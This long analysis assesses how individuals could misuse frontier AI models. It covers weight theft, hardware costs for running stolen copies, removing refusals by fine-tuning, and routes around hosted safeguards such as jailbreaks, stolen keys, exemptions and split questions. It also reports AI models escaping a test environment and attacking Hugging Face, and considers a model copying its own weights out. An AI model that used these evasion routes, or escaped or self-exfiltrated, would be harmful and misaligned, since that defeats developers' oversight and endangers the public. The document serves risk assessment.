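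RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, even though they disagreed a lot about other non-digital threats. But RAND's category of insiders includes employees with any sort of grievance, and most grievances don't lead to mass murder. Even an insider who was planning mass murder might not need the model. It is easier to imagine an insider leaking the weights out of anger or conviction, or selling them, than stealing them to kill people. That person may never intend to hurt anyone, and the harm would come from whoever obtained the copy.

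Weights are easier to guard than ideas because nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. An engineer can remember a training technique and explain it to others after leaving, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to the list of threats.

### Does AI help move individuals up a class?

RAND's scores are estimates from 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. It said that seven of the 38 vectors, including social engineering and password cracking, could change very rapidly. AI models have since become much better at hacking. If a model can supply the skill that a lone attacker lacks, the OC1 and OC2 scores may no longer describe what individuals can do.

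The most useful public tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It found that in 2023 models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks, suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete expert tasks that typically require more than ten years. On the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The earlier GPT-5.4 averaged 52.4%.

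A thief has to find the weights and get them out as well as break in, so tests of whole operations are more relevant to theft than tests of single skills. AISI runs these tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company from start to finish. In the earlier calculation, a thief with a 50% chance at each of five steps had a 3% chance of completing them all. If a model raises the chance at each step to 90%, the chance of completing all five rises to 59%.

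Progress was also accelerating when AISI last estimated it. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts take, was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its estimate three months earlier. At the faster rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year instead of less than threefold. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is newer, so these results probably understate what the best models can do now.

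However, none of this shows that a model could steal a frontier developer's weights. AISI's ranges give the model initial network access, so it doesn't have to break in, and they lack some of the security of a well-defended company. In an exercise that compared two ranges, AISI also tested seven models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, to measure the models' underlying capabilities. An ordinary customer of a hosted service has to get past those classifiers or use a model that doesn't have them.

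Real incidents make the simulations harder to dismiss. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into secure systems belonging to others. Those agents ran on their developers' computing power, which an individual would not have, but they did get past whatever defences these real systems had.

Whether this moves an individual from OC2 to OC3 depends on what the syndicate has that the individual lacks. RAND judges 14 vectors feasible for OC3 but not for OC2. About six of them depend mainly on digital skill, such as finding weaknesses in the access control system itself, and a good model could plausibly help a lot with those. Most of the rest involve physical access, eavesdropping, suppliers, or employees to bribe or threaten. A model could write a persuasive message to an employee, but it can't give a lone attacker the money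 for a large bribe or get them into a data centre.

AI might also make up for a lack of time. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study of how much models help human attackers, advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. Someone who would have given up after a week could leave a model working on the problem for months, if they can pay for it.

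The evidence suggests that AI can give some amateurs roughly the abilities of lone professionals, and can bring lone professionals part of the way to the digital abilities of a syndicate, though not far enough to treat them as full OC3 attackers. A developer that relies on SL2 to keep individuals out is relying on a judgement about what one person could do in 2024, and I don't expect that judgement to hold for a person with a 2026 model. But developers can also use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, often with models that attackers can't get yet, so it isn't obvious that a thief's chances have improved overall.

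A novice with an AI model good enough to help them break into a frontier developer already has a formidable hacking tool, so stealing another model would add less to the harm they could do with computers. The theft makes more sense for someone who can get a model's help with hacking but not with biology.

### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Leaks like those of the Meta and Mistral models don't require a break-in.

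The lack of confirmed thefts is limited evidence that none have happened, because publicly known attacks are only a subset of all attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public, and a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The record is probably better evidence about individuals, who are worse at covering their tracks and have no intelligence service to do it for them. Even so, a careful person who copied a model and used it privately might leave no public trace.

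Companies may also choose not to disclose a theft publicly. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have committed to track serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office. A theft of frontier weights would presumably qualify, but reporting it to the regulator would not necessarily make it public.

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of the security measures against such attempts. He referred to individuals only indirectly, warning that theft by a hostile "non-state actor" could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters'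 requests for comment. This account comes from the French version of a Reuters story by Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

Alper writes that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known. The safety report found no confirmed cases, but Alper's looser wording might include the earlier leaks. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly reported distillation, in which Chinese companies train their own models on the answers of American ones. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors and gives it the lowest score for OC1 and OC2, but distillation produces an imitation of the model without taking the original weights.

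Khanna's question about attempts is more useful than a question about successes would have been, because zero thefts could mean that security is excellent or that nobody has tried very hard. If the companies disclose how many attempts they have detected, and how many came from people working alone, we can start to distinguish between those explanations.

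## What it takes to run a stolen model

A cheap disk can store stolen weights, even though the file is very large. But running the model at a useful speed requires holding all of the weights in fast memory next to the processors, and that memory is expensive.

### How much memory a model needs

Developers give the size of a model as a number of parameters, which for this purpose are the same thing as weights. The memory it needs is roughly:

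*memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + overhead + working memory for the conversation*

Spheron, a company that sells cloud computing, allows 5% of the size of the weights for overhead. The person running the model has some control over the rest.

The number of bytes per parameter depends on how precisely the computer stores each number. Finished models are commonly stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantisation rounds the numbers so that they take up less space. Each parameter needs one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the rounding is coarse and may make the model worse.

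The working memory stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that the computer doesn't have to recalculate them each time it adds a word. In a common design, each token needs 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where heads are the parts of a layer that draw on earlier text. With invented but plausible values of 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, this comes to about 0.33 MB per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, would need 33 GB, and thirty such conversations at once would need about a terabyte. A single user therefore needs little memory beyond the weights, while a service with many users may need as much memory for their conversations as for the weights.

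Many of the largest models are "mixture-of-experts" models. Parts of such a model consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used to produce a token are called the active parameters. All the parameters have to be in memory, however, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. According to Thunder Compute, another cloud company, the number of total parameters determines how many chips you rent, while the number of active parameters determines how fast the model runs and how much computing each token takes.

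### A trillion-parameter example

The sizes of closed frontier models aren't public, so the best guide to the requirements is a large open-weight model. The French company Mistral released the weights of one, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. According to CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026), it has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which roughly 49 billion are active for each token. (Some sources put the active count at 52 billion, which includes the layers that convert text into numbers and back.) According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the router picks four of 128 experts at each step, and one further expert is always active.

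The chips that run such models are called accelerators or GPUs. Two of Nvidia's data-centre accelerators are the H200, with 141 GB of memory, and the newer B200, with 192 GB. The formula gives these results for Large 4, before any conversation starts:

| Precision | Weights | With 5% overhead | Accelerators that would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.10 TB | 2.21 TB | Two servers with eight B200s each (3.07 TB) |
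| 8 bits | 1.05 TB | 1.10 TB | Eight B200s (1.54 TB), or just barely eight H200s (1.13 TB) |
| 4 bits | 0.53 TB | 0.55 TB | Four B200s (0.77 TB) |

Published requirements are close to this. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) calls for a server with eight GPUs and over 1 TB of GPU memory. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, written for a French Apple news site, reports that Mistral asks for four B200s or the similar B300s to run the 4-bit version. The 4-bit file is about 0.61 TB, somewhat more than the formula predicts, probably because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors to limit rounding errors and often keep the most sensitive layers at a higher precision.

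The number of active parameters limits speed because the chips have to read those parameters from memory for each new token. At 4 bits, 49 billion parameters take up about 25 GB. A machine that reads 800 GB per second could produce at most about 32 tokens per second for one user, enough for a 750-word answer in half a minute. If every parameter were active, the same answer would take about 11 minutes.

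More extreme compression makes the model small enough for a powerful desktop computer. Lautier mentions unofficial 2-bit versions of 302 to 378 GB, which would fit on an Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory, and a 1-bit version of 233 GB. Nobody has published measurements of how much worse these versions are. For milder compression, Mistral found that its previous large model performed worse at 4 bits when the context exceeded 64,000 tokens, and it recommends the 8-bit version for such cases.

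Compressing a model too much makes its answers worse, as some jailbreaks do, and this matters to someone who wants months of help with one project. A thief who compresses a frontier model enough to run it on a desktop may end up with something no better than an open-weight model that anyone can download.

The stolen model may also be larger than Large 4. A model with 3 trillion parameters, for example, would need more than 3 TB of memory at 8 bits, so it would take at least three servers with eight B200s each. Even at 4 bits, the formula gives slightly more memory than one such server has. Linking servers to work as one machine is considerably harder than using a single server. However, capable models are getting smaller, so the hardware needed for any given level of ability will fall.

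### Renting and buying the hardware

Accelerator prices vary between sellers and change from month to month, so the calculations below assume round figures of $5 an hour to rent one B200-class accelerator and $400,000 to buy a server with eight of them.

At those prices, four accelerators cost $20 an hour and eight cost $40. The purchase price of the eight-accelerator server would cover 10,000 hours of rental, or almost 14 months of continuous use, and the buyer would still have to pay for electricity. Buying makes sense for a company that uses its hardware constantly for years, but it makes very little sense for an individual. An individual would also have to explain to a supplier what the server is for and find somewhere to put it, and Lautier says the four-B200 setup belongs in a data centre, not a living room.

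Rental costs depend on how long the person keeps the hardware running:

| Use | Hours | Four accelerators | Eight accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-hour session | 3 | $60 | $120 |
| 39 four-hour sessions | 156 | $3,120 | $6,240 |
| Three weeks without a break | 504 | $10,080 | $20,160 |
| Six months without a break | 4,368 | $87,360 | $174,720 |

RAND's lone professional has up to $10,000 for a whole operation, and its amateur has up to $1,000. If each had the same amount again to run the model, the professional could rent four accelerators for 500 hours and the amateur could rent them for 50. Neither could come close to affording six months of continuous use. For the professional to afford it, prices would have to be nearly nine times lower than assumed.

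### A few answers or continuous agents

Anthropic expects a biological novice to need dozens of answers. At half a minute each, these would take less than an hour of computing, though the person would need longer to read them and think of the next question. Even the amateur's 50 hours might be enough.

The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models much more heavily, at a rate of about 900 prompts over 39 four-hour sessions. Renting hardware for every full session would cost $3,120 to $6,240, which only the professional could afford. But the server would be idle most of the time, while the user carried out experiments. If each answer contained 1,500 tokens, the model would take only 7.5 hours to write all 900 at 50 tokens per second.

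The hosted version of the same model would be far cheaper. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. If each of the 900 prompts had 3,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, the whole project would cost less than $5. The self-hosting user pays at least 600 times as much for the full sessions, because a hosted service spreads its hardware costs across many customers, while a single user pays for all the idle time. A thief who let other people use the copy could share the cost with them.

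Spheron calculated that self-hosting Mistral's earlier open-weight models becomes cheaper than using Mistral's hosted service only at between 350 million and 1.6 billion tokens a day, which is more than one cluster can process. It concludes that self-hosting makes sense for control over data and not for saving money, even though it sells the hardware for self-hosting. The cost difference would be smaller for a stolen frontier model, because developers of closed frontier models often charge more than Mistral does. But the individual is mainly paying for privacy, and a few thousand dollars is not a lot for someone who is planning a mass murder and whose alternative is a service that keeps records.

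Cyber misuse takes far more computing. An agent that attacks a network reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again, possibly for days. In the chart that Mistral published with Large 4, average use on a public benchmark for coding agents is in the millions of tokens per task, on an axis that runs up to 20 million. The novice's 900 questions and answers add up to about 4 million, so one programming task can use as many tokens as the novice uses in eight weeks. Much of an agent's total is probably text that it rereads at each step, which takes less computing than writing new text.

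Agents can also work around the clock, and keeping one server of them running for three weeks would cost an attacker $10,000 to $20,000. If a server with eight accelerators could run 50 agents at a reasonable speed, which is an invented number, then running a thousand at once would take 20 servers and cost $19,200 a day, a budget for a crime syndicate or a state.

The cost of hardware rules out large, continuous operations by people who have to pay for it themselves, but it does little to stop a short attack on a chosen target. Renting eight accelerators for an attack as quick as the three-hour cloud takeover that Anthropic reported would cost $120. Criminals may also make money from their attacks, and can treat the hardware as a business expense. Some of them already break into cloud accounts and could run the model at a victim's expense.

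For an individual, hardware is therefore a weaker barrier to biological misuse than to sustained cyber misuse. Biological misuse is also where a lasting private copy is most useful.

### What money does not settle

Someone who steals a model gets none of the help available to people who download Large 4, unless they steal that too. Mistral publishes instructions with the weights, and the makers of popular inference software have already adapted their programs to run the model. Mistral's launch command for the previous version is two lines long.

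To run the weights, the thief needs a program that matches the model's architecture. The names and sizes of the lists of numbers in the file reveal much of that architecture, but some details are harder to infer from them, such as how the model tracks word order or exactly how the router chooses experts. The thief also needs the table that converts text into tokens. A mistake in any of these can produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. A subtler mistake might leave the model fluent but wrong more often than it should be, and a novice would have trouble telling this apart from the model's ordinary errors.

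The seriousness of this obstacle depends on how the weights were stolen. An intruder who reaches the machines that serve the model to customers may find the serving code alongside the weights. An insider may already know the architecture. But serving code often relies on the developer's other systems, and may be written for hardware that nobody rents out by the hour, so it may not run elsewhere.

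Even with full documentation, running a model of this size takes some skill. CodeReport Global lists the settings an operator must get right for Large 4, including how to divide the model among accelerators, how long a conversation to allow and how many requests to handle at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that misuse risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases very large open-weight models and so has an interest in the conclusion.

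Tse and colleagues are probably right about large-scale use and serious retraining, but they are less convincing about a person who only wants to ask the model questions. Many individuals could afford the rental costs above, and an AI coding assistant can now help with much of the setup. A request for such help would not necessarily look suspicious, because many honest people also want to run large models on rented machines.

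In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic considered what would happen if Claude Opus 4.6 copied its own weights to an outside server and tried to keep itself running there. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the copy would shut down because it ran out of money or hit technical errors. This suggests that keeping a frontier model running is harder than starting it once. But it is weak evidence about what a person with a 2026 model could manage, because a human thief has a bank account and can try again after an error, and newer models are better at engineering than Opus 4.6.

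Renting also leaves traces. The rental company has the customer's account details, payment record and network logs, and it can see that the customer uploaded a huge file and used several expensive accelerators. Someone who rents by the session has to upload the file again each time or leave it on the company's disks in between. The company would have little reason to be suspicious, because honest users of open-weight models do the same things, and it doesn't normally read what a customer's model writes. The records would help if the police already had a suspect, or if a developer discovered a theft and asked rental companies to look for its model. Renting is more private than using a hosted service, where the developer can read the user's questions, but it isn't completely private.

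### Which safeguards survive the theft

The classifier guards and monitoring stay with the developer. Even if a thief took the guards' code along with the weights, nothing would force them to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes external safeguards of this kind as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. This applies to stolen copies as much as to downloaded ones.

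A stolen model's trained refusals come with its weights and can be quite effective against a casual user, but someone with a copy can remove them by fine-tuning. Mistral reports that Large 4, as released, refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. Casper and colleagues point out that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make this sufficiently laborious.

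Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. Anthropic also notes that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect a model's behavior.

Refusals are so fragile partly because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share, so fine-tuning only has to stop the refusals. If the developer left that knowledge out of the training data, the person with the copy has to teach it to the model, which should be much harder. Two studies from 2025 tested these two situations.

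In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace tried to make the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as they could before its release. They trained it by trial and error, with access to a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats. They also trained it to solve hacking exercises. It did worse in both biology and cybersecurity than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" capability level. It may have slightly extended what open-weight models of the time could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the open-weight frontier.

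The test was demanding by design because the researchers had OpenAI's training tools, expertise and computing power, none of which an individual with a stolen copy would have. If they couldn't make gpt-oss very dangerous, a lone amateur almost certainly couldn't. However, the result depends on how capable the model was to begin with. o3 is now several generations old. Someone who stole a frontier model from 2026 would start with a far more capable model than the OpenAI team had after all its training, and would mainly need to remove the refusals.

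The second study, *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested whether fine-tuning could restore knowledge that had been filtered out of a model's training data. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the text they had identified as being about dangerous biology. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects.

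300 million tokens is about 225 million words, or more than 2,000 books, and the text has to be about the right subject. A person with a small collection of documents and a rented server would probably have far less. Retraining the whole model also takes several times as much memory as running it, although some methods need less memory because they train only a small addition to the model.

The filtering has a significant gap, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The user then has to find the information, which is part of what they would have wanted the model to do. But somebody who can find the right documents and not understand them might still get useful help from a model that was not trained on them.

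Later evidence on filtering is mixed. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, report that Wallace's team found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They infer that the details of the method may matter a great deal. The effects of filtering seem to last when developers remove whole fields of science or engineering, but filtering works less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues also don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. This uncertainty is important here because Large 4 has about 150 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

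Filtering may not be an option for hacking. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether it can separate closely linked abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems. A developer that wants its model to find and fix security flaws has to let it learn what those flaws look like.

The developers of closed models have commercial reasons not to remove whole fields of biology either. One of Anthropic's life sciences customers can exempt up to 10,000 of its users from the classifier guards, which would be no use to them if the model knew no biology. Anthropic says that removing some training data somewhat hampered its models' capabilities, but the virology scores of Opus 4.6 suggest that most of the knowledge useful to a drug company is still in the weights.

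Individuals who steal a closed frontier model would probably face only one remaining safeguard, the model's refusals, and a publicly known jailbreak might get past those without retraining.

### Internal versions without refusals

Some stolen copies may have no refusals to remove. Developers make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which answer almost anything, because it is hard to test what a model could do in the wrong hands if it refuses every dangerous question. Anthropic has a version of Claude Opus 4.5 with reduced refusals, which it uses to test for dangerous capabilities and to produce training data for its classifier guards. Anthropic describes it as a lightly fine-tuned variant of the production model, so a thief would lose little by taking it instead.

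OpenAI disclosed that versions of its models without guardrails had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* then warned that outsiders with bad intentions could get access to such models because AI companies' security is poor. In OpenAI's case, the models got out by attacking other systems over the network, and nobody stole the weights. But the incident confirmed that unrestricted versions of very capable models exist and run on real infrastructure, sometimes before the public has access to any version.

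It is hard for outsiders to judge whether a reduced-refusal version of a model is easier to steal than the public one. Fewer machines need to hold it, since it doesn't have to serve millions of customers, but researchers need to experiment with it, and experiments tend to require more flexible access than a finished product does. Anthropic puts each derivative of a model in the same protection category as the original. This keeps a reduced-refusal version out of a lower category, but the category doesn't reflect how much more useful that version would be to a thief who can't retrain a model.

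## Misusing the developer's own service

Someone who misuses a hosted model avoids nearly all of a weight thief's practical problems. The developer has already bought the hardware and got the model running, and the user pays only a subscription or a few dollars for tokens. However, the developer also filters dangerous requests, keeps records and can close the account. The user's main difficulty is getting past the filters or finding somewhere they aren't running.

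Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic because, according to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Not all of Anthropic's hosted models have classifier guards. In February 2026, the weaker ones, including Claude Sonnet 4, relied mainly on refusal training and enforcement of usage rules. Anthropic argued that these models would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them.

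### Public jailbreaks

Jailbreaks that anyone can find with a web search are free and take little skill to use, but none seems to have worked well against the guarded models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since it launched its upgraded guards in May 2025. The firms it pays to search private parts of the internet hadn't found one either, although Anthropic admits they may not have got into the right places.

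Anthropic had expected a worse record, with highly effective public jailbreaks available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. At that rate, an eight-week project would include between five and eleven days with a working jailbreak. A novice who saved up their questions might get most of the help they wanted on those days, because asking questions takes far less time than the months of laboratory work. The prediction was therefore less reassuring than it sounds, and a record of no such days is much better.

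Repairs have gone less well. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had effective fixes for the small number of jailbreaks its testers had found, and evidence that it could repair many jailbreaks rapidly. By February 2026 it had repaired all except the most recent, but more slowly than it had hoped. It didn't publish the repair times. A slow repair does limited harm while only the company and one honest tester know about the weakness. But if somebody published a good jailbreak, the repair time would determine how long anyone could use it.

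These results don't carry over to other developers' services. A service without classifier guards depends on the model's refusals, and Anthropic points out that public jailbreaks bypass the refusals of most current models. Other companies may have guards that work just as well, but outsiders can't check this if the companies don't publish results. Differences between services matter because a person who fails to get past one company's guards can try another company's model or, in principle, steal model weights.

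A narrow jailbreak that works for an afternoon could be enough for an intrusion, so a graded severity scale suits cyber misuse better than a search for universal jailbreaks alone. Anthropic now grades the severity of cyber jailbreaks by adding four scores, according to SecurityBrief UK, and staff can raise the grade if it seems to understate the danger. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets the highest grade, CJS-4.

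### Finding or buying a private jailbreak

An attacker could instead look for a jailbreak that nobody else knows about. Anthropic pays people to look for new jailbreaks, which gives some idea of the difficulty. Approved testers sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions that the guards should block. A new universal jailbreak earns up to $45,000, and partial successes earn less. An average of more than 100 testers a month have taken part since May 2025.

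Anthropic concludes that even fairly extensive testing finds only a limited number of universal jailbreaks. In its limited tests, most of them seemed to make the model's answers significantly worse. Many exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the weaknesses behind a known jailbreak may also block unreported ones.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of universal jailbreaks its testers found. If it was nine in the first nine months (an invented figure), a hundred testers would have found one jailbreak for every hundred tester-months of work. An attacker of average ability who searched for six months would then have about a 6% chance of finding one. The true chance could be higher, because many testers probably do this only in their spare time. But an attacker works under worse conditions than a tester, who gets a free account for testing. Someone who sends hundreds of blocked biology questions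 from an ordinary account creates a record of the behaviour the developer is looking for.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report leads thezvi to conclude that the UK's AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and to doubt that AISI is anywhere near the limit of what is possible. The small number of jailbreaks from the bounty programme therefore partly reflects who took part. Still, AISI is a government institute with specialist staff, so its success is better evidence of what an organised group could do than of what a lone amateur could.

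An amateur might try to buy a jailbreak from such a group, but the bounty makes this expensive. A seller who could earn $45,000 by reporting the jailbreak to Anthropic would want more than that from a single buyer, which is over four times the budget of RAND's lone professional. The seller could instead earn $50,000 by selling to ten buyers at $5,000 each. But each buyer would have a jailbreak that Anthropic might pay $45,000 for, and the first to report it could make a profit of up to $40,000. The other buyers would lose access when Anthropic fixed the weakness.

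The bounty only works if criminals claim it instead of selling the jailbreak, and they may do both. One hacker in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. A jailbreak seller could similarly sell a few copies and then claim the reward. The jailbreak would work for the buyers for a while, but they couldn't count on it for months. Anthropic also watches for signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more on the black market than it pays, since the bounty would then lose much of its effect.

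### Stolen and leaked keys

An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the service. Customers often leak keys by accident, for instance in published code, and criminals collect and sell them. Anthropic says a stolen key gives a thief something to sell, computing power at the victim's expense, and cover, because the service attributes the thief's activity to the key's owner.

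Stolen keys recur in Anthropic's cases of cyber misuse. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month. The hacktivist switched between keys to blend in with the rightful owners' traffic, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which included people's political opinions. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, found AI keys while breaking into companies and switched to using them for their own attacks. One of those keys lasted about three weeks.

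These cases give a partial picture of what offenders do. Anthropic chose the notable ones from among the people it caught, so the cases leave out anyone who misused the service undetected. All the cyber cases also involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

A stolen key gives access to somebody else's account, but it doesn't normally disable the safeguards. Access alone is enough for a hacker if the model will already do most of what they want. A person who wants help with a biological weapon gets free use of the service and a false identity, but still has to get past the biology classifiers. To avoid the classifiers, they would need a key from one of the few customers exempt from them, and Anthropic specifically looks for leaks of those keys.

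Buyers of stolen access can also become victims. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, but a different model answered the customers' questions and the group's software stole their login details. A novice would struggle to notice the substitution because they would be relying on the model for knowledge they don't have.

Reaching an unreleased model is harder. A Russian-speaking criminal who had demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million in an earlier extortion attempt targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, looking for a pre-release version of Claude. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways of reaching the model. All of them failed, although the attacker stole one AI vendor's keys for several developers' services.

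### Trusted-user exemptions

Anthropic exempts some customers whose legitimate work the guards would block. Besides the life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had exemptions in February 2026. Anthropic also offers Claude without the guards to US government users on classified networks. Millions of people hold the necessary security clearances, but they can use this version only on isolated networks and from approved locations.

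Anthropic vets applicants by hand and monitors how exempt customers use its models. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who can show they need one. An amateur with no job in the field would have to build a convincing career or invent a convincing company, and either could take longer than the weapons project. Stealing an exempt user's key would be quicker if the attacker could find one.

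This route is much easier for a biologist who already works for an exempt customer. This person needs no jailbreak, gets the model's full ability and can keep using it for as long as the job lasts. The main deterrent is the risk of detection, because the employer and Anthropic can trace the questions to a named employee.

Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions over time, and security work will probably add to the demand. Its cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, cover activities such as penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission. Anthropic expects to block many of these activities until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". This gives security professionals a strong reason to want exemptions, and criminals a strong reason to pose as professionals. According to the September threat report, some groups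 already try to get access to restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

### Harmless-looking questions

The cheapest approach is for the user to pay for an ordinary account, break the project into questions that each seem innocent, and put the answers together. Because no single question has to look suspicious, detection is probably less likely than with any other route that is still open.

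Someone who can divide a weapons project into harmless parts, and recognise which answers matter, already understands much of the project. The approach therefore suits a trained scientist with a few gaps in their knowledge better than a novice. Anthropic considers significant help by this route unlikely because it designed its safeguards to limit such tactics, but it doesn't publish a test of how well they do so.

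WDBO (2026), a US broadcaster, reports that unnamed actors tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request was for help making a virus more harmful. If the users in these cases were scientific researchers, as the Washington Examiner reported, they could word later requests more carefully.

A developer can catch more of these harmless-looking questions by blocking more of biology, but that also blocks a lot of honest research. After users of Fable 5 ran into this problem, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to interrupt many fewer harmless requests, and checked that the new version still generally responded to harmful and dual-use research. The classifier may still miss some cases, and a person who asks harmless-looking questions relies on such misses.

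Users whom the safeguards stop may still get some help from an older model, within any safeguards that model has. When Fable 5's cyber classifiers detect a hacking request, the service passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5, which came from the same training run, is far better at skills such as developing exploits.

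In biology, a person could settle for a weaker model that has no safeguards. In Anthropic's planning trial, Sonnet 4 improved people's plans less than half as much as Opus 4 did. This supports Anthropic's view that the weaker model adds little risk, but someone using it would still get more help than from the internet alone.

### The two access failures disclosed in August 2026

The evidence so far concerns people who try to get around safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that many people had been using its models with no safeguards in place.

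The first failure was the eleven-month gap in the biology classifiers on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that a marker meant only for internal use caused the gap. The marker turned off both blocking and logging, so no review system received the traffic.

Outside vendors hired and vetted the contractors. Anthropic admits that many of these vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", its term for people who might try to make known weapons. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. An attacker in one of these jobs would have had this access for up to eleven months.

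The roughly 50,000 contractors generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. That is almost three times the roughly 900 prompts that a regular participant in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would have sent. Most of the conversations were short, which is only weakly reassuring because a person can ask many questions across separate short conversations.

The later search of the transcripts is better evidence. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had written. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that had no innocent explanation, plus 30 from deliberate testing, and found only a handful of conversations that could be put to both good and harmful use. A search like this should catch most open requests for help with a weapon. It would be less likely to catch a patient person whose questions all looked harmless, but such a person had less need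 of a platform without safeguards.

In February, Anthropic had written that any period with the guards down would be somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, "although worse", and that it expected such periods to be rare. For the contractors, one such period lasted eleven months, during which Anthropic truthfully reported that it knew of no public universal jailbreak. It also regularly sent test questions through its own service and Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that the guards blocked the same content on all of them. The feedback platforms weren't on its list of places where misuse might happen.

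The Next Web reports that in the second failure, some people working for Anthropic's data-labelling vendors used a security flaw to steal a key, which gave them access to models their jobs didn't cover. The opening existed for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. An outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out. Nobody took the weights or reached customers' data.

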